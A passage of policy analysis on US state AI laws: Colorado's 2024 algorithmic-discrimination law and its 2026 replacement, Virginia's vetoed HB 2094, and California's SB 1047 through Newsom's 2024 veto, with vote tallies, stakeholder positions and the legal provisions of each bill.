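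He signed mainly because the law's delayed start left time to change it. He wrote that the bill's guardrails, limitations and "long timeline for implementation" were adequate for him to sign it, according to Route Fifty's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024). Earlier that month he had told reporters that the delay would leave "ample time for any improvements". He also hoped the law would further the conversation about AI, "especially at the national level", as Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported.

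Most of the letter concerned his reservations. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that opposed the law, quotes his warning of a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers of AI" in its commentary *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*. He worried about the burden of reporting to the attorney general, notifying consumers and handling appeals, and about the effect on an industry he considered important to the state. He also thought a patchwork of state rules could discourage innovation and competition.

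Polis's most specific legal objection was about intent. He wrote that anti-discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional discrimination, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent", and he asked the legislature to reexamine that choice before the law took effect. He overstated the contrast. Federal employment law has covered some unintentional discrimination since the Supreme Court decided *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and SB 24-205 applied only to impacts that were "unlawful". The standard was also reasonable care, so a careful company would not have broken the law merely because its system produced a bad result. The new requirement was that companies look for discrimination before anyone complained. Polis made a stronger point when he asked stakeholders to consider the effect of a separate anti-discrimination framework for AI alone, since a landlord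 who used a biased scoring system would have faced duties that a landlord with biased staff did not.

Polis wrote that consumer protection in this area was better handled by a federal law that would "limit and preempt varied compliance burdens on innovators". If Congress did not act, he wanted the legislature to amend SB 24-205 in line with evidence-based recommendations. According to Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium*, he supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. The moratorium would have put Colorado's law at risk.

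Lamont made the same complaint about a patchwork that month and used it to stop Connecticut's bill. Polis evidently thought he could sign Colorado's bill and fix it later, but this was harder than he expected. He could block the law by himself until 17 May 2024, but afterwards he needed majorities in both chambers to change it, and Rodriguez could keep the law as it was by withdrawing any revision he disliked.

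### The promise to revise

Polis's letter made him a useful ally for the law's opponents. On 24 May, a week after the signing, trade associations wrote to thank him for his concerns and say that the legislature had left the "overwhelming majority" of their own unaddressed. Their letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), repeated his phrase about an industry "fueling critical technological advancements" almost word for word.

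On 13 June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez published a joint letter promising to revise the law. In the letter, released by the State of Colorado (2024), they wrote that businesses had warned of "prohibitively high costs", job losses and trouble raising capital. They proposed to:

- narrow the definition of AI to the highest-risk systems;
- put the duties on developers rather than on smaller companies that use AI inside other software;
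- replace advance disclosure with investigations by the attorney general after the fact;
- make the consumer's right of appeal a right to complain to the attorney general;
- consider other ways to make the state welcoming to early-stage companies.

They also said they were open to delaying the law.

The plan would have left little of SB 24-205 if carried out in full. A tenant would have had to complain to a state office about an algorithmic score she didn't know she had received. Rodriguez signed the letter less than a month after the bill became law. He may have hoped that an agreed process would protect the rest of his bill, though he didn't give that reason in the letter. Weiser had also changed his position considerably, since his office had wanted more guardrails that spring.

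### Two failed revisions in 2025

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318 at the end of April 2025, about a week before the session ended. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), so the central element of the 2024 law was already up for negotiation a year before the legislature repealed it. The bill would also have delayed the most demanding requirements until 2027 and doubled the size limit for exempt businesses, to fewer than 100 workers.

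Industry still opposed it. In KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado's first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025), Seth Sternberg, head of a technology firm and member of the legislature's AI task force, called it a "last-minute, poorly executed patch". Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association warned that the new wording might require a bank to notify customers every time it blocked a card payment for suspected fraud. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's labor federation, answered that industry had received "90% of what they wanted" but that companies could not agree on how they should be regulated.

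Weiser did not support the bill as introduced either. In *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318* (2025), he called the 2024 law "problematic" and recommended a one-year delay. He thought a sensible first step would be for deployers to disclose their use of AI in consequential decisions, without having to carry out impact assessments. He believed developers should do the assessments and start-ups should be exempt. He also worried that policing every organization that used such a system would be a "massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

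On 5 May, with two days of the session left, Rodriguez asked the Senate's business committee to shelve his own bill. The committee agreed, 5 to 2, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025). He had prepared a short delay of the law, to April 2026, but dropped it after the Colorado Technology Association kept objecting. Republican senator Mark Baisley wanted to delay the law to January 2027. The Denver Gazette's *Gov. Jared Polis, Democrats press for delay in implementation of AI law* (2025) reported that the committee considered neither delay, although the official summary shows that it rejected a Baisley amendment 4 to 3.

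The decision seems to have surprised Polis. Hours later he sent legislators a letter asking them to "take action now" and postpone the law until January 2027. Weiser, Denver's mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet and two members of Congress, Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, also signed it. All were Democrats, and they warned against "driving business away from our state". But any bill needed two votes in the Senate that day to pass before adjournment, and the Senate had moved on to other business. The legislature, which Democrats controlled, adjourned without postponing the law.

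Polis tried again in August by calling a special session, mainly about the state budget. He added the AI law to the agenda, citing its "impending and costly implementation", according to StateScoop. Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act* reports that legislators arrived with four rival AI bills and that more than 150 lobbyists had an interest in the result. One bill would have repealed the law outright. Rodriguez proposed rewriting it around transparency, and Michael Carter, a Democratic representative from Aurora, had a competing bill with industry support.

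Rodriguez had warned that the session was too short for a deal. "We shouldn't be focusing on this in special session," he said, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). He did announce an agreement, but it fell apart. According to Denver7's *Colorado's special session comes to dramatic end with collapse of AI deal*, he said business groups, consumer advocates, labor and educators had all come together, but "big tech didn't like the deal because they don't like the liability." The Colorado Sun (2025) compared the mood to a hostage situation, since legislators could not go home until they had settled the AI question.

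Rodriguez ended the standoff by cutting his bill down to a new start date for the law, 30 June 2026. The National Law Review's *Colorado Legislature Passes a Five-Month Delay for Colorado's AI Act* (2025) reported that the House briefly voted for 1 October before accepting his date by 48 votes to 14. The Senate's final vote was 29 to 3, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Floor Vote* (2025), and Plural Policy's *SB 25B-004* (2025) records that Polis signed the bill on 28 August. The law's text had survived two attempts to rewrite it, but its duties had not yet started, and legislators would meet again in January with almost a whole session to change them.

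### The federal order and the xAI lawsuit

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws singled out Colorado's, on the theory that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. That argument would apply better to a chatbot that altered a true answer to seem even-handed than to a landlord who checks whether scoring software wrongly marks down one group of tenants. The landlord's check is meant to make the results more accurate.

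The order gave the attorney general 30 days to create its litigation task force and the commerce secretary 90 days to list the most burdensome state laws. A state with a law on the list could lose some of its federal broadband money. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, with exemptions for child safety, data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. The exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, so they did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law. They would have covered SB 24-205 only where it applied to the state's own use of AI.

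An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Colorado's law stood until a court or the legislature acted. In April 2026, xAI, the company founded by Elon Musk that makes the chatbot Grok, sued in federal court to block it. xAI argued mainly that the law violated the First Amendment by controlling its models' output. The Justice Department then joined the case on xAI's side, which let it challenge a state AI law without filing its own suit. The department argued that the law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to guard against unequal effects but still let them use AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

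Later in April, before it had decided any of this, the court granted a request from xAI and the state to pause the case, and the state held off on enforcement. Colorado's legislators now knew that keeping the 2024 text would mean defending it against the federal government.

### What SB 26-189 removed and kept

In January 2026 the mayors of Denver, Aurora and Colorado Springs urged the legislature to change the law, warning that it risked "driving jobs out of Colorado" and would cost millions of dollars to implement, as Complete Colorado (2026) reported. Polis had also convened a task force. It spent six months on a new policy framework, and the replacement bill adopted many of its recommendations, according to Colorado House Democrats' *House Passes Bill to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

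Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) shows that SB 26-189 went from introduction to signature in 13 days. Rodriguez introduced it on 1 May 2026. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 on 7 May, and the House passed an amended version 57 to 6 on 9 May. The Senate accepted the changes 34 to 1 on 12 May, and Polis signed the bill on 14 May. Baisley, who had wanted a longer delay in 2025, was a co-sponsor.

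The new law replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "automated decision-making technology," meaning technology that processes personal data and produces output used to make, guide or assist a decision about a person. Its duties apply only when the output is more than a trivial factor in a consequential decision and affects the outcome. The table compares the new law with the one it replaced.

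| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program, impact assessment and annual review | Yes | No |
| Duty to report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | No |
| Public statement about the systems a company offers or uses | Yes | No |
| Documentation from developers to deployers | Yes | Yes |
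| Notice to the consumer | Yes | Yes, but a prominent public notice or link is enough |
| Explanation of an unfavorable decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of an unfavorable decision | If technically feasible | To the extent commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation, until 2030 |

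Much of the new wording addresses particular complaints. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) excludes fraud prevention, a concern of the bankers. Logan Cerkovnik, who runs a Denver AI start-up, feared in 2024 that his company would be liable if a bank misused its general-purpose tool to screen loan applications. The new law exempts chatbots if their makers do not market them for consequential decisions and their terms of use forbid using them that way. It also adopts the arrangement Weiser suggested in May 2025, in which deployers disclose what they are doing but do not have to assess it.

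The replacement law has a separate section on liability, the issue that Rodriguez blamed for the collapse in August 2025. Developers and deployers can both be sued under existing anti-discrimination laws when an automated system materially influences a decision, and courts must divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended or marketed it. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other, because a large software company could otherwise make every small customer sign such a clause.

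The human review provision is the hardest to judge. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, and look at the underlying evidence rather than simply defer to the system. But a company must provide the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and one that rejects thousands of applicants a week will probably argue that reviewing every rejection is not. The attorney general must adopt rules on this by 1 January 2027, and they could make a large difference.

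The law applies to decisions made from that date. Its final section postpones nearly the whole act until 1 January 2027, without an exception for the repeal. Read literally, this leaves the 2024 duties formally in force from 30 June 2026 until the end of the year. The practical effect was probably small, since only Weiser could enforce them and he had been calling the 2024 law problematic for a year.

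### Why the legislature replaced the law

The lawsuit came too late to explain much of the bill's content. By April 2026, Polis's task force had been at work for months, and Rodriguez had offered a year earlier to give up the duty of reasonable care. The lawsuit may well have helped the bill pass so quickly and by such wide margins, because anyone tempted to hold out for the 2024 text now had to consider a federal court case. But with the start date seven weeks away, legislators might have accepted the same bill without the lawsuit.

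Industry's influence is easier to see in the text of the 2026 law. Companies had objected to impact assessments, duties on deployers and liability for other people's use of their products, and the law removed or narrowed all of these. But in May and August 2025, technology companies had rejected revisions that would have weakened the existing law, which kept the stricter version in place for another year. They risked facing the original duties on 30 June 2026 if the legislature deadlocked again.

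Polis's doubts had the most effect at the beginning. After he signed the law with a letter calling for changes, hardly anyone treated the text as final, and within a month its sponsor had agreed to revise it. His power was limited after that, and neither his May 2025 letter nor the special session produced a new text. The task force did, probably because it gave business and consumer groups time to negotiate before a bill existed.

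Approaching deadlines best explain when the legislature acted. It delayed the law in August 2025, about five months before the February start date, and replaced it in the last days of the 2026 session, its last regular chance before the new June start date. Polis had counted on the long timeline to produce improvements, but for most of the two years it gave each side a reason to wait, and serious concessions came only near the deadlines.

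### The case for the signature

Supporters of Polis's decision to sign can argue that it achieved more than a veto would have. In 2024 the consumer group Consumer Reports praised him for extending baseline protections to people subject to AI decisions, and called on the legislature to strengthen them. Workday, which makes human resources software, saw the law as a "critical first step" towards a common approach among states. Neither got what it hoped for, but the law forced legislators, companies and labor to keep negotiating for two years. The task force that the administration had wanted instead of a bill in 2024 would have worked without the deadline of a law's start date, and could easily have produced only a report.

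The replacement is also stronger than the one Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez sketched in June 2024. They wanted to drop advance disclosure and turn the right of appeal into a right to complain to the state. The final law keeps the notice, the explanation and the human review, and unlike the 2024 law it has no exemption for small businesses. In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the sponsors argued that people who lose a job or a home because of an automated decision deserve to know the criteria and to correct mistakes. The explanation may also help people use older laws, since a rejected applicant who learns that software scored her could use that information to begin a discrimination claim.

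SB 24-205 required companies to look for discrimination in their own systems. Under SB 26-189, that task mostly falls to the people they turn down, who see only their own cases and may not notice a pattern across thousands of decisions. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 and two-fifths of a full-time position for the first year. Connecticut's fiscal office expects its attorney general to need about ten times as much for SB 5, though that law covers many more subjects.

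Still, Colorado's law covers more kinds of decisions than Connecticut's SB 5, which requires notice only for employment decisions. Colorado's rights to notice, explanation and review also apply to housing, lending, education, public benefits, and parts of insurance and health care. From January 2027, a prospective tenant in Denver whose application an algorithm rejects can ask for a person to review the decision, a right that tenants in Hartford don't have.

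## Virginia: the 2025 veto of a high-risk AI law

In February 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, the High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act. It was the second state legislature, after Colorado's, to pass a general bill on AI in decisions about people. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed the bill on 24 March. Its sponsor, Michelle Maldonado, a Democratic delegate and former technology lawyer, had proposed an earlier version, HB 747, in 2024.

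According to Plural Policy's *HB 2094*, the House passed the bill 51 to 47, the Senate amended it and passed it 21 to 19, and the House accepted the Senate's version 52 to 46. The votes in favor nearly matched the number of seats Democrats held, which was 51 in the House and 21 in the Senate. With the same attendance and votes, Maldonado would have been 14 votes short of an override in the House and six short in the Senate. The House let the veto stand on 2 April.

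### What HB 2094 required

The *High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer and Deployer Act* (2025), which the Virginia General Assembly sent to Youngkin, covered companies doing business in Virginia that built high-risk AI systems for use there or used them to make consequential decisions there. Those decisions concerned parole, education, employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance, marital status and legal services. The bill placed no duties on government bodies, so it would not have restricted a parole board's use of scoring software, but the company that sold the software would have had to comply.

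Whether Virginia's bill covered a decision depended largely on how far a human took part in it. Colorado's 2024 law applied when an AI output assisted in a decision and could change the result. Virginia's bill also required the output to be the "principal basis" for the decision, meaning that the company used it without human review or involvement, or without "meaningful consideration by a human". If a landlord's software ranked applicants and a manager read the files before choosing, the bill would not have applied. If the manager just clicked "approve" on whatever the software recommended, the landlord's lawyers could have argued, and probably would have, that the click counted as involvement.

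The duties closely followed Colorado's, including the duty of care against algorithmic discrimination, the documents that developers would have had to give their customers, and the deployers' risk management programs and impact assessments. Deployers would also have had to tell people what the system measured and how it affected the decision.

People who received an unfavorable decision would have been entitled to reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, but only if the decision relied on personal data they had not supplied themselves. A rental applicant whom the software rejected based only on her own application form would have had none of these rights. It was also unclear whether job applicants would have had them. The employment law firm Ogletree Deakins pointed out that the list of decisions included access to employment, but the definition of "consumer" excluded people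 acting in an employment context.

The bill's exemptions removed many of the decisions it seemed to cover. *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)*, the full text in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, shows that banks, credit unions and mortgage lenders counted as compliant if a regulator's guidance on high-risk AI applied to them. Telehealth providers and state-supervised insurers were exempt, as were hospitals and doctors covered by federal health privacy law if the AI's recommendations took effect only when a clinician acted on them. Another clause protected a company's ability to "provide a product or service specifically requested by a consumer", which could have included apartments and loans. Courts might have limited that clause, because the bill required them to read exemptions narrowly and required companies to prove that they qualified.

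The law would have taken effect on 1 July 2026, and only the attorney general could have enforced it. The maximum penalty would have been $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for a willful violation, plus legal costs. The attorney general could have given a company 45 days to fix a problem first.

Virginia's bill was narrower than Colorado's law in its trigger, its exemptions and the rights it gave individuals. Tatiana Rice of the Future of Privacy Forum also said, in an analysis quoted in Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025), that companies would not have had to report to the attorney general or make public disclosures. The claim about public disclosures is slightly too strong, since deployers would have had to make a summary of how they managed discrimination risks "readily available". HB 2094 was broader than Colorado's law in one respect,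 as it had no exemption for small businesses.

### Youngkin's reasons

Unlike Lamont in Connecticut, Youngkin did not publicly threaten a veto. Andrews reported that Youngkin's intentions were unknown when the bill passed (*Virginia Legislature passes AI bill, but unclear if governor will sign it*). The governor's explanation of the veto, *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), fits on one page.

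His most specific objection was that the bill placed an "especially onerous burden" on smaller firms and start-ups without large compliance departments. The bill did not exempt them, which gives the objection some force. A landlord with three employees who let software choose tenants would have needed the same risk management program and impact assessment as a national chain. But that landlord could have avoided these duties by seriously considering each application before deciding. A start-up that built such software would have found it harder to comply, because it would have had to write the documentation whatever its customers did.

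Youngkin also called the bill's framework too "rigid" for a fast-moving industry. The bill did write its definitions into statute, including a list of 19 excluded technologies, from calculators to web hosting. Its risk management rules were more flexible. Companies could follow the latest version of the National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI framework, so their obligations could have changed without new legislation.

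Youngkin wrote that his administration had met its goal of helping to launch 10,000 start-ups, and had added thousands of technology jobs and hundreds of millions of dollars in growth. He warned that HB 2094 risked "turning back the clock on Virginia's economic growth". His figures describe what happened before the bill, and he did not say how many of the start-ups worked on AI or estimate how many the bill would deter. His warning that Virginians might lose access to some technology is easier to believe because, as with Connecticut's bill, a company could not have escaped the law by moving but could have stopped selling a product in the state.

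He then argued that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers. He was right that HB 2094 would have made no new outcome illegal, because it covered only "unlawful" discrimination. But it would have added a duty to look for discrimination, and notices telling people that software was judging them. According to the legal tracker Ungovr, the state's Consumer Data Protection Act lets Virginians opt out of automated profiling that has legal or similarly significant effects. A rejected tenant can hardly use that right if she does not know that software scored her, and libel law does not help her.

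As an alternative, Youngkin pointed to Executive Order 30, which he had issued in January 2024. It created a task force and set standards for AI in state government, which companies that contract with state agencies must also follow, as Ogletree Deakins explained. The task force's final report, *Commonwealth of Virginia AI Strategy* (2026), credited the order with ensuring that a human reviews AI outputs and makes the final decision. But the order could not replace HB 2094 for people dealing with private landlords or employers, because the bill regulated private companies and exempted government, while the order applied mainly to government and its contractors. Even within government, the order's effect is doubtful. More than two years after it was issued, Mirshahi (2026) reported in *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns* that the state still had unclear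 rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks.

Youngkin could have returned the bill with amendments, as *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* (Andrews, 2025) noted, and an exemption for small firms would have answered his most concrete complaint. His choice to veto it instead suggests that he objected to the whole framework. He did sign some AI legislation, including another Maldonado bill the same day, HB 2124, which applied fraud and defamation law to AI-generated content. That bill needed a second vote in 2026 to take effect, and Ungovr reports that the legislature never held one.

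### Critics on both sides

Maldonado said she was disappointed, and that HB 2094 would have stopped companies from using AI to discriminate in housing, health care and education. According to Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025), she had offered to keep negotiating if Youngkin signed the bill, before it took effect, much as Polis had hoped to do in Colorado. She seems to have expected the veto. In an interview the week before, she promised to "try again" and pointed to social media as an example of what happens when law falls behind technology.

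Business groups wanted a veto. As in Colorado, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) complained of a lack of analysis, this time of the bill's effect on smaller businesses. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, compared the bill to the European Union's regulatory model, which it blamed for slower growth. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress, another industry group, told CIO Dive that emerging technologies were key to the state's economic future. The head of one industry-backed group predicted that Virginia would go "from an AI hub into a ghost town", although a company could often have avoided the bill's requirements by having a person make the decision.

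Several consumer advocates disliked the bill for the opposite reason. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) had opposed it unless legislators amended it. In *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025), EPIC said it was "pleased" with the veto because the exemptions would have made the law almost meaningless. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, which had praised Polis for signing Colorado's law, said the Virginia bill had "serious shortcomings". However, the Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI disclosure rules, supported the bill.

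Maldonado's concessions therefore drove away allies without winning over business or the governor. She may have needed them to pass the bill in the Senate, where losing two votes would have defeated it. But a sponsor facing a governor of the other party needs either his agreement or enough public support to make a veto politically risky. Leading consumer groups wanted this bill to fail, so Youngkin risked little by vetoing it.

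### Did the bill affect data centers?

Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, according to the Virginia AI Task Force. Commentators connected the veto to this concentration. The law firm Reed Smith, for example, called Virginia the "Data Center Capital of the World" and said Youngkin's approach should help the state's businesses stay at the forefront of AI.

HB 2094 did not regulate data centers. It excluded data storage, networking and web hosting from its definition of high-risk systems, and it had no rules on buildings, electricity or water. Its duties depended on where a company made decisions about people, regardless of where its servers were. For example, it would not have covered a Texas landlord who screened Texas tenants with software running in northern Virginia. Youngkin's veto statement did not mention data centers.

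A defender of the veto could reply that the big cloud companies both run data centers and sell AI, and might invest less in a state they considered hostile. In 2026 Virginia gave them more direct reasons to complain by enacting laws on data centers' noise, water reporting and backup generators, all listed in Williams Mullen's *General Assembly “Hot Topic” Bills* (2026). It also introduced a tax on energy consumption that the new governor, Abigail Spanberger, called the first of its kind in the nation. Legislators were evidently willing to impose costs on data centers in the same session in which they postponed most AI rules.

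### The 2026 session under a Democratic governor

Democrats won the governorship and enlarged their House majority in November 2025. Maldonado told the law firm Fisher Phillips that she planned to bring back HB 2094 in a version limited to health care (*Virginia lawmaker reveals plan to regulate AI in healthcare*, 2025). She was also cautious about letting individuals sue, recalling that Democrats had lost power after moving quickly the last time they controlled the state government.

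No successor to HB 2094 became law. The closest was Senator Saddam Salim's SB 586, which would have made health insurers disclose how they used AI on claims and barred them from relying on it alone. It passed the Senate, but a House committee postponed it until 2027. The FAIR AI Act would have required developers to disclose information about their models. CCIA (2026) opposed the House version, which failed, and a Senate committee postponed the Senate version by 14 votes to 0, according to VPAP's *SB365*. None of these bills reached Spanberger for a decision.

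Cliff Hayes, a Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, mattered most. VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) describes his three tests. A bill could not conflict with the state's data protection law, significantly affect the budget, or put federal broadband money at risk under Trump's December 2025 order. Hayes said more than $800 million of a nearly $1.5 billion allocation was at risk. He also thought many of the bills were technically unsound, and said of new policy that "it's not always the greatest thing to be first". Lamont had said much the same in Connecticut.

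In February, Salim told VPM News that concerns about the federal threat were "real". By the spring, he was calling the order a "smoke screen" for legislators who were moving too slowly, and doubted that his bill would have cost the state any money, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026). Connecticut passed SB 5 under the same threat, so the order did not make legislation impossible, though Virginia may have had more to lose. Hayes's other objections would have remained without the order.

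Hayes's own bill, HB 797, was also scaled back. It began as a licensing scheme for independent organizations that check whether AI systems meet safety standards, according to VPAP's *HB797*. The final version, Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), only ordered a study of the idea, due on 1 November 2026. The bill passed 84 to 14 and 40 to 0, and Spanberger signed it, according to Fathom (2026), an organization that promotes such checks.

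### Party or person?

Party explains the 2025 outcome well. Nearly every Democrat supported HB 2094, nearly every Republican opposed it, and a Republican governor vetoed it. Party explains much less about 2026, when Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office and still postponed narrower bills. Spanberger's office said it was working with sponsors so that AI bills would fit her goal of "making Virginia the top state in the nation for business". Lamont and Polis, also Democrats, had similar concerns about how AI bills would affect business.

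The change of governor is nevertheless a poor test of whether Youngkin himself was the obstacle, because Trump's order created a new federal threat about five weeks before Spanberger took office. She might have signed HB 2094 in 2025, but she might also have vetoed it, since she rejected enough of her own party's bills in 2026 to provoke the complaints covered in Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Spanberger defends veto wave as frustrated Democrats push back* (2026).

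Her position has since shifted. In September 2026 she issued *Executive Order 22 (2026)* (Governor of Virginia, 2026), which created a new AI task force and declared that without federal leadership "states must do more". The order covers data centers and AI risk under separate headings. That month she also asked Congress for a national framework, as *Virginia Governor Spanberger Urges Congress to Set National AI Guardrails* (2026) reported. In October, when the legislature's audit commission published recommendations on AI, Hayes said that Virginia would regulate the technology in 2027, according to Kutner (2026), in *Delegate*. The bills his committee postponed can come back in the 2027 session, and Spanberger may then have to sign or veto one.

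## California: SB 1047 vetoed in 2024, SB 53 signed in 2025

The disputed bills in Connecticut, Colorado and Virginia mainly concerned AI used in decisions about people, but California's best-known dispute was over a frontier AI law. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter bill by the same senator. The differences between the two bills are unusually good evidence of what he objected to in SB 1047.

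### What SB 1047 required

The final version of California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered any AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. It would also have covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year. The agency could not have lowered the cost thresholds, so a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train would have stayed outside the law.

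SB 1047 aimed to prevent "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, as well as other harms of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, such as in a textbook, so developers would not have been liable for such harm.

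SB 1047 would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, write a safety and security protocol, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and of every copy the developer controlled. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangers and when it would shut the model down. The developer would have published a redacted version, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

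SB 1047's strictest rule would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer would have judged that risk itself, without needing state approval, and the attorney general could have sued if the developer failed to take reasonable care. In deciding what was reasonable, a court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of other companies with similarly powerful models.

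SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the audit report. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) or a model acting without a user's request. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and be able to shut down those customers' work.

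Under SB 1047, if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one. The attorney general could also have asked for damages, punitive damages and court orders.

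The bill would also have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The governor would have appointed five members, subject to Senate confirmation, and legislative leaders the other four. The board would have approved the state's computing thresholds, its rules for auditors and its safety guidance, but had no power to license models.

### Supporters and opponents

The Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly passed an amended version 48 to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate accepted the changes 30 to 9 the next day. The Senate's 30 votes were enough to override a veto, but the Assembly's 48 were six short of the 54 needed.

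Opposition in the Senate grew from one vote to nine even though Wiener had weakened the bill between the two votes. Bustamante reports that Wiener amended it substantially in mid-August in response to industry advice, dropping a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury. The main opponents still opposed the bill.

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 because they feared it would hamper innovation, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) noted that Anthropic stopped short of a full endorsement. It also listed venture capitalists and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, among the opponents, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA among the supporters. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton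 and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill. According to KQED, industry insiders on both sides, members of Congress and Hollywood celebrities lobbied the governor's office over the course of a month.

Some of the criticism of SB 1047 was inaccurate. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) argued that opponents had misdescribed several provisions, including the "kill switch" and the range of developers covered. The bill's text supports Brookings on the kill switch. Developers would have had to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, so Meta would not have had to disable copies of an open model that other people had downloaded.

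However, developers of open models had reason to worry. The law firm Gibson Dunn, in *Regulating the Future* (2024), expected the bill's requirements to have a broader impact than its focus on the most powerful models suggested, including on open-source models. The bill would have banned releasing a model if it or modified copies of it posed an unreasonable risk. A company that publishes its model's weights can't control how others modify them, so it would have had to predict what others might do and defend that prediction in court if it turned out to be wrong.

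### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, one day before his deadline. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he accepted much of Wiener's case. He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and thought a California-only approach "may well be warranted". In Connecticut that spring, Lamont had objected to any state acting alone. Newsom objected to this particular bill, arguing that it measured risk by a model's size, ignored how people used a system, and lacked a basis in evidence.

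Newsom argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous. The premise is sound, since a modest model trained on biological data might help someone make a weapon more than a much larger general chatbot would, and the bill's $100 million threshold would have excluded it. But this is an argument for covering more models, and the veto left the large ones without binding safety rules too. In his office's reply, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

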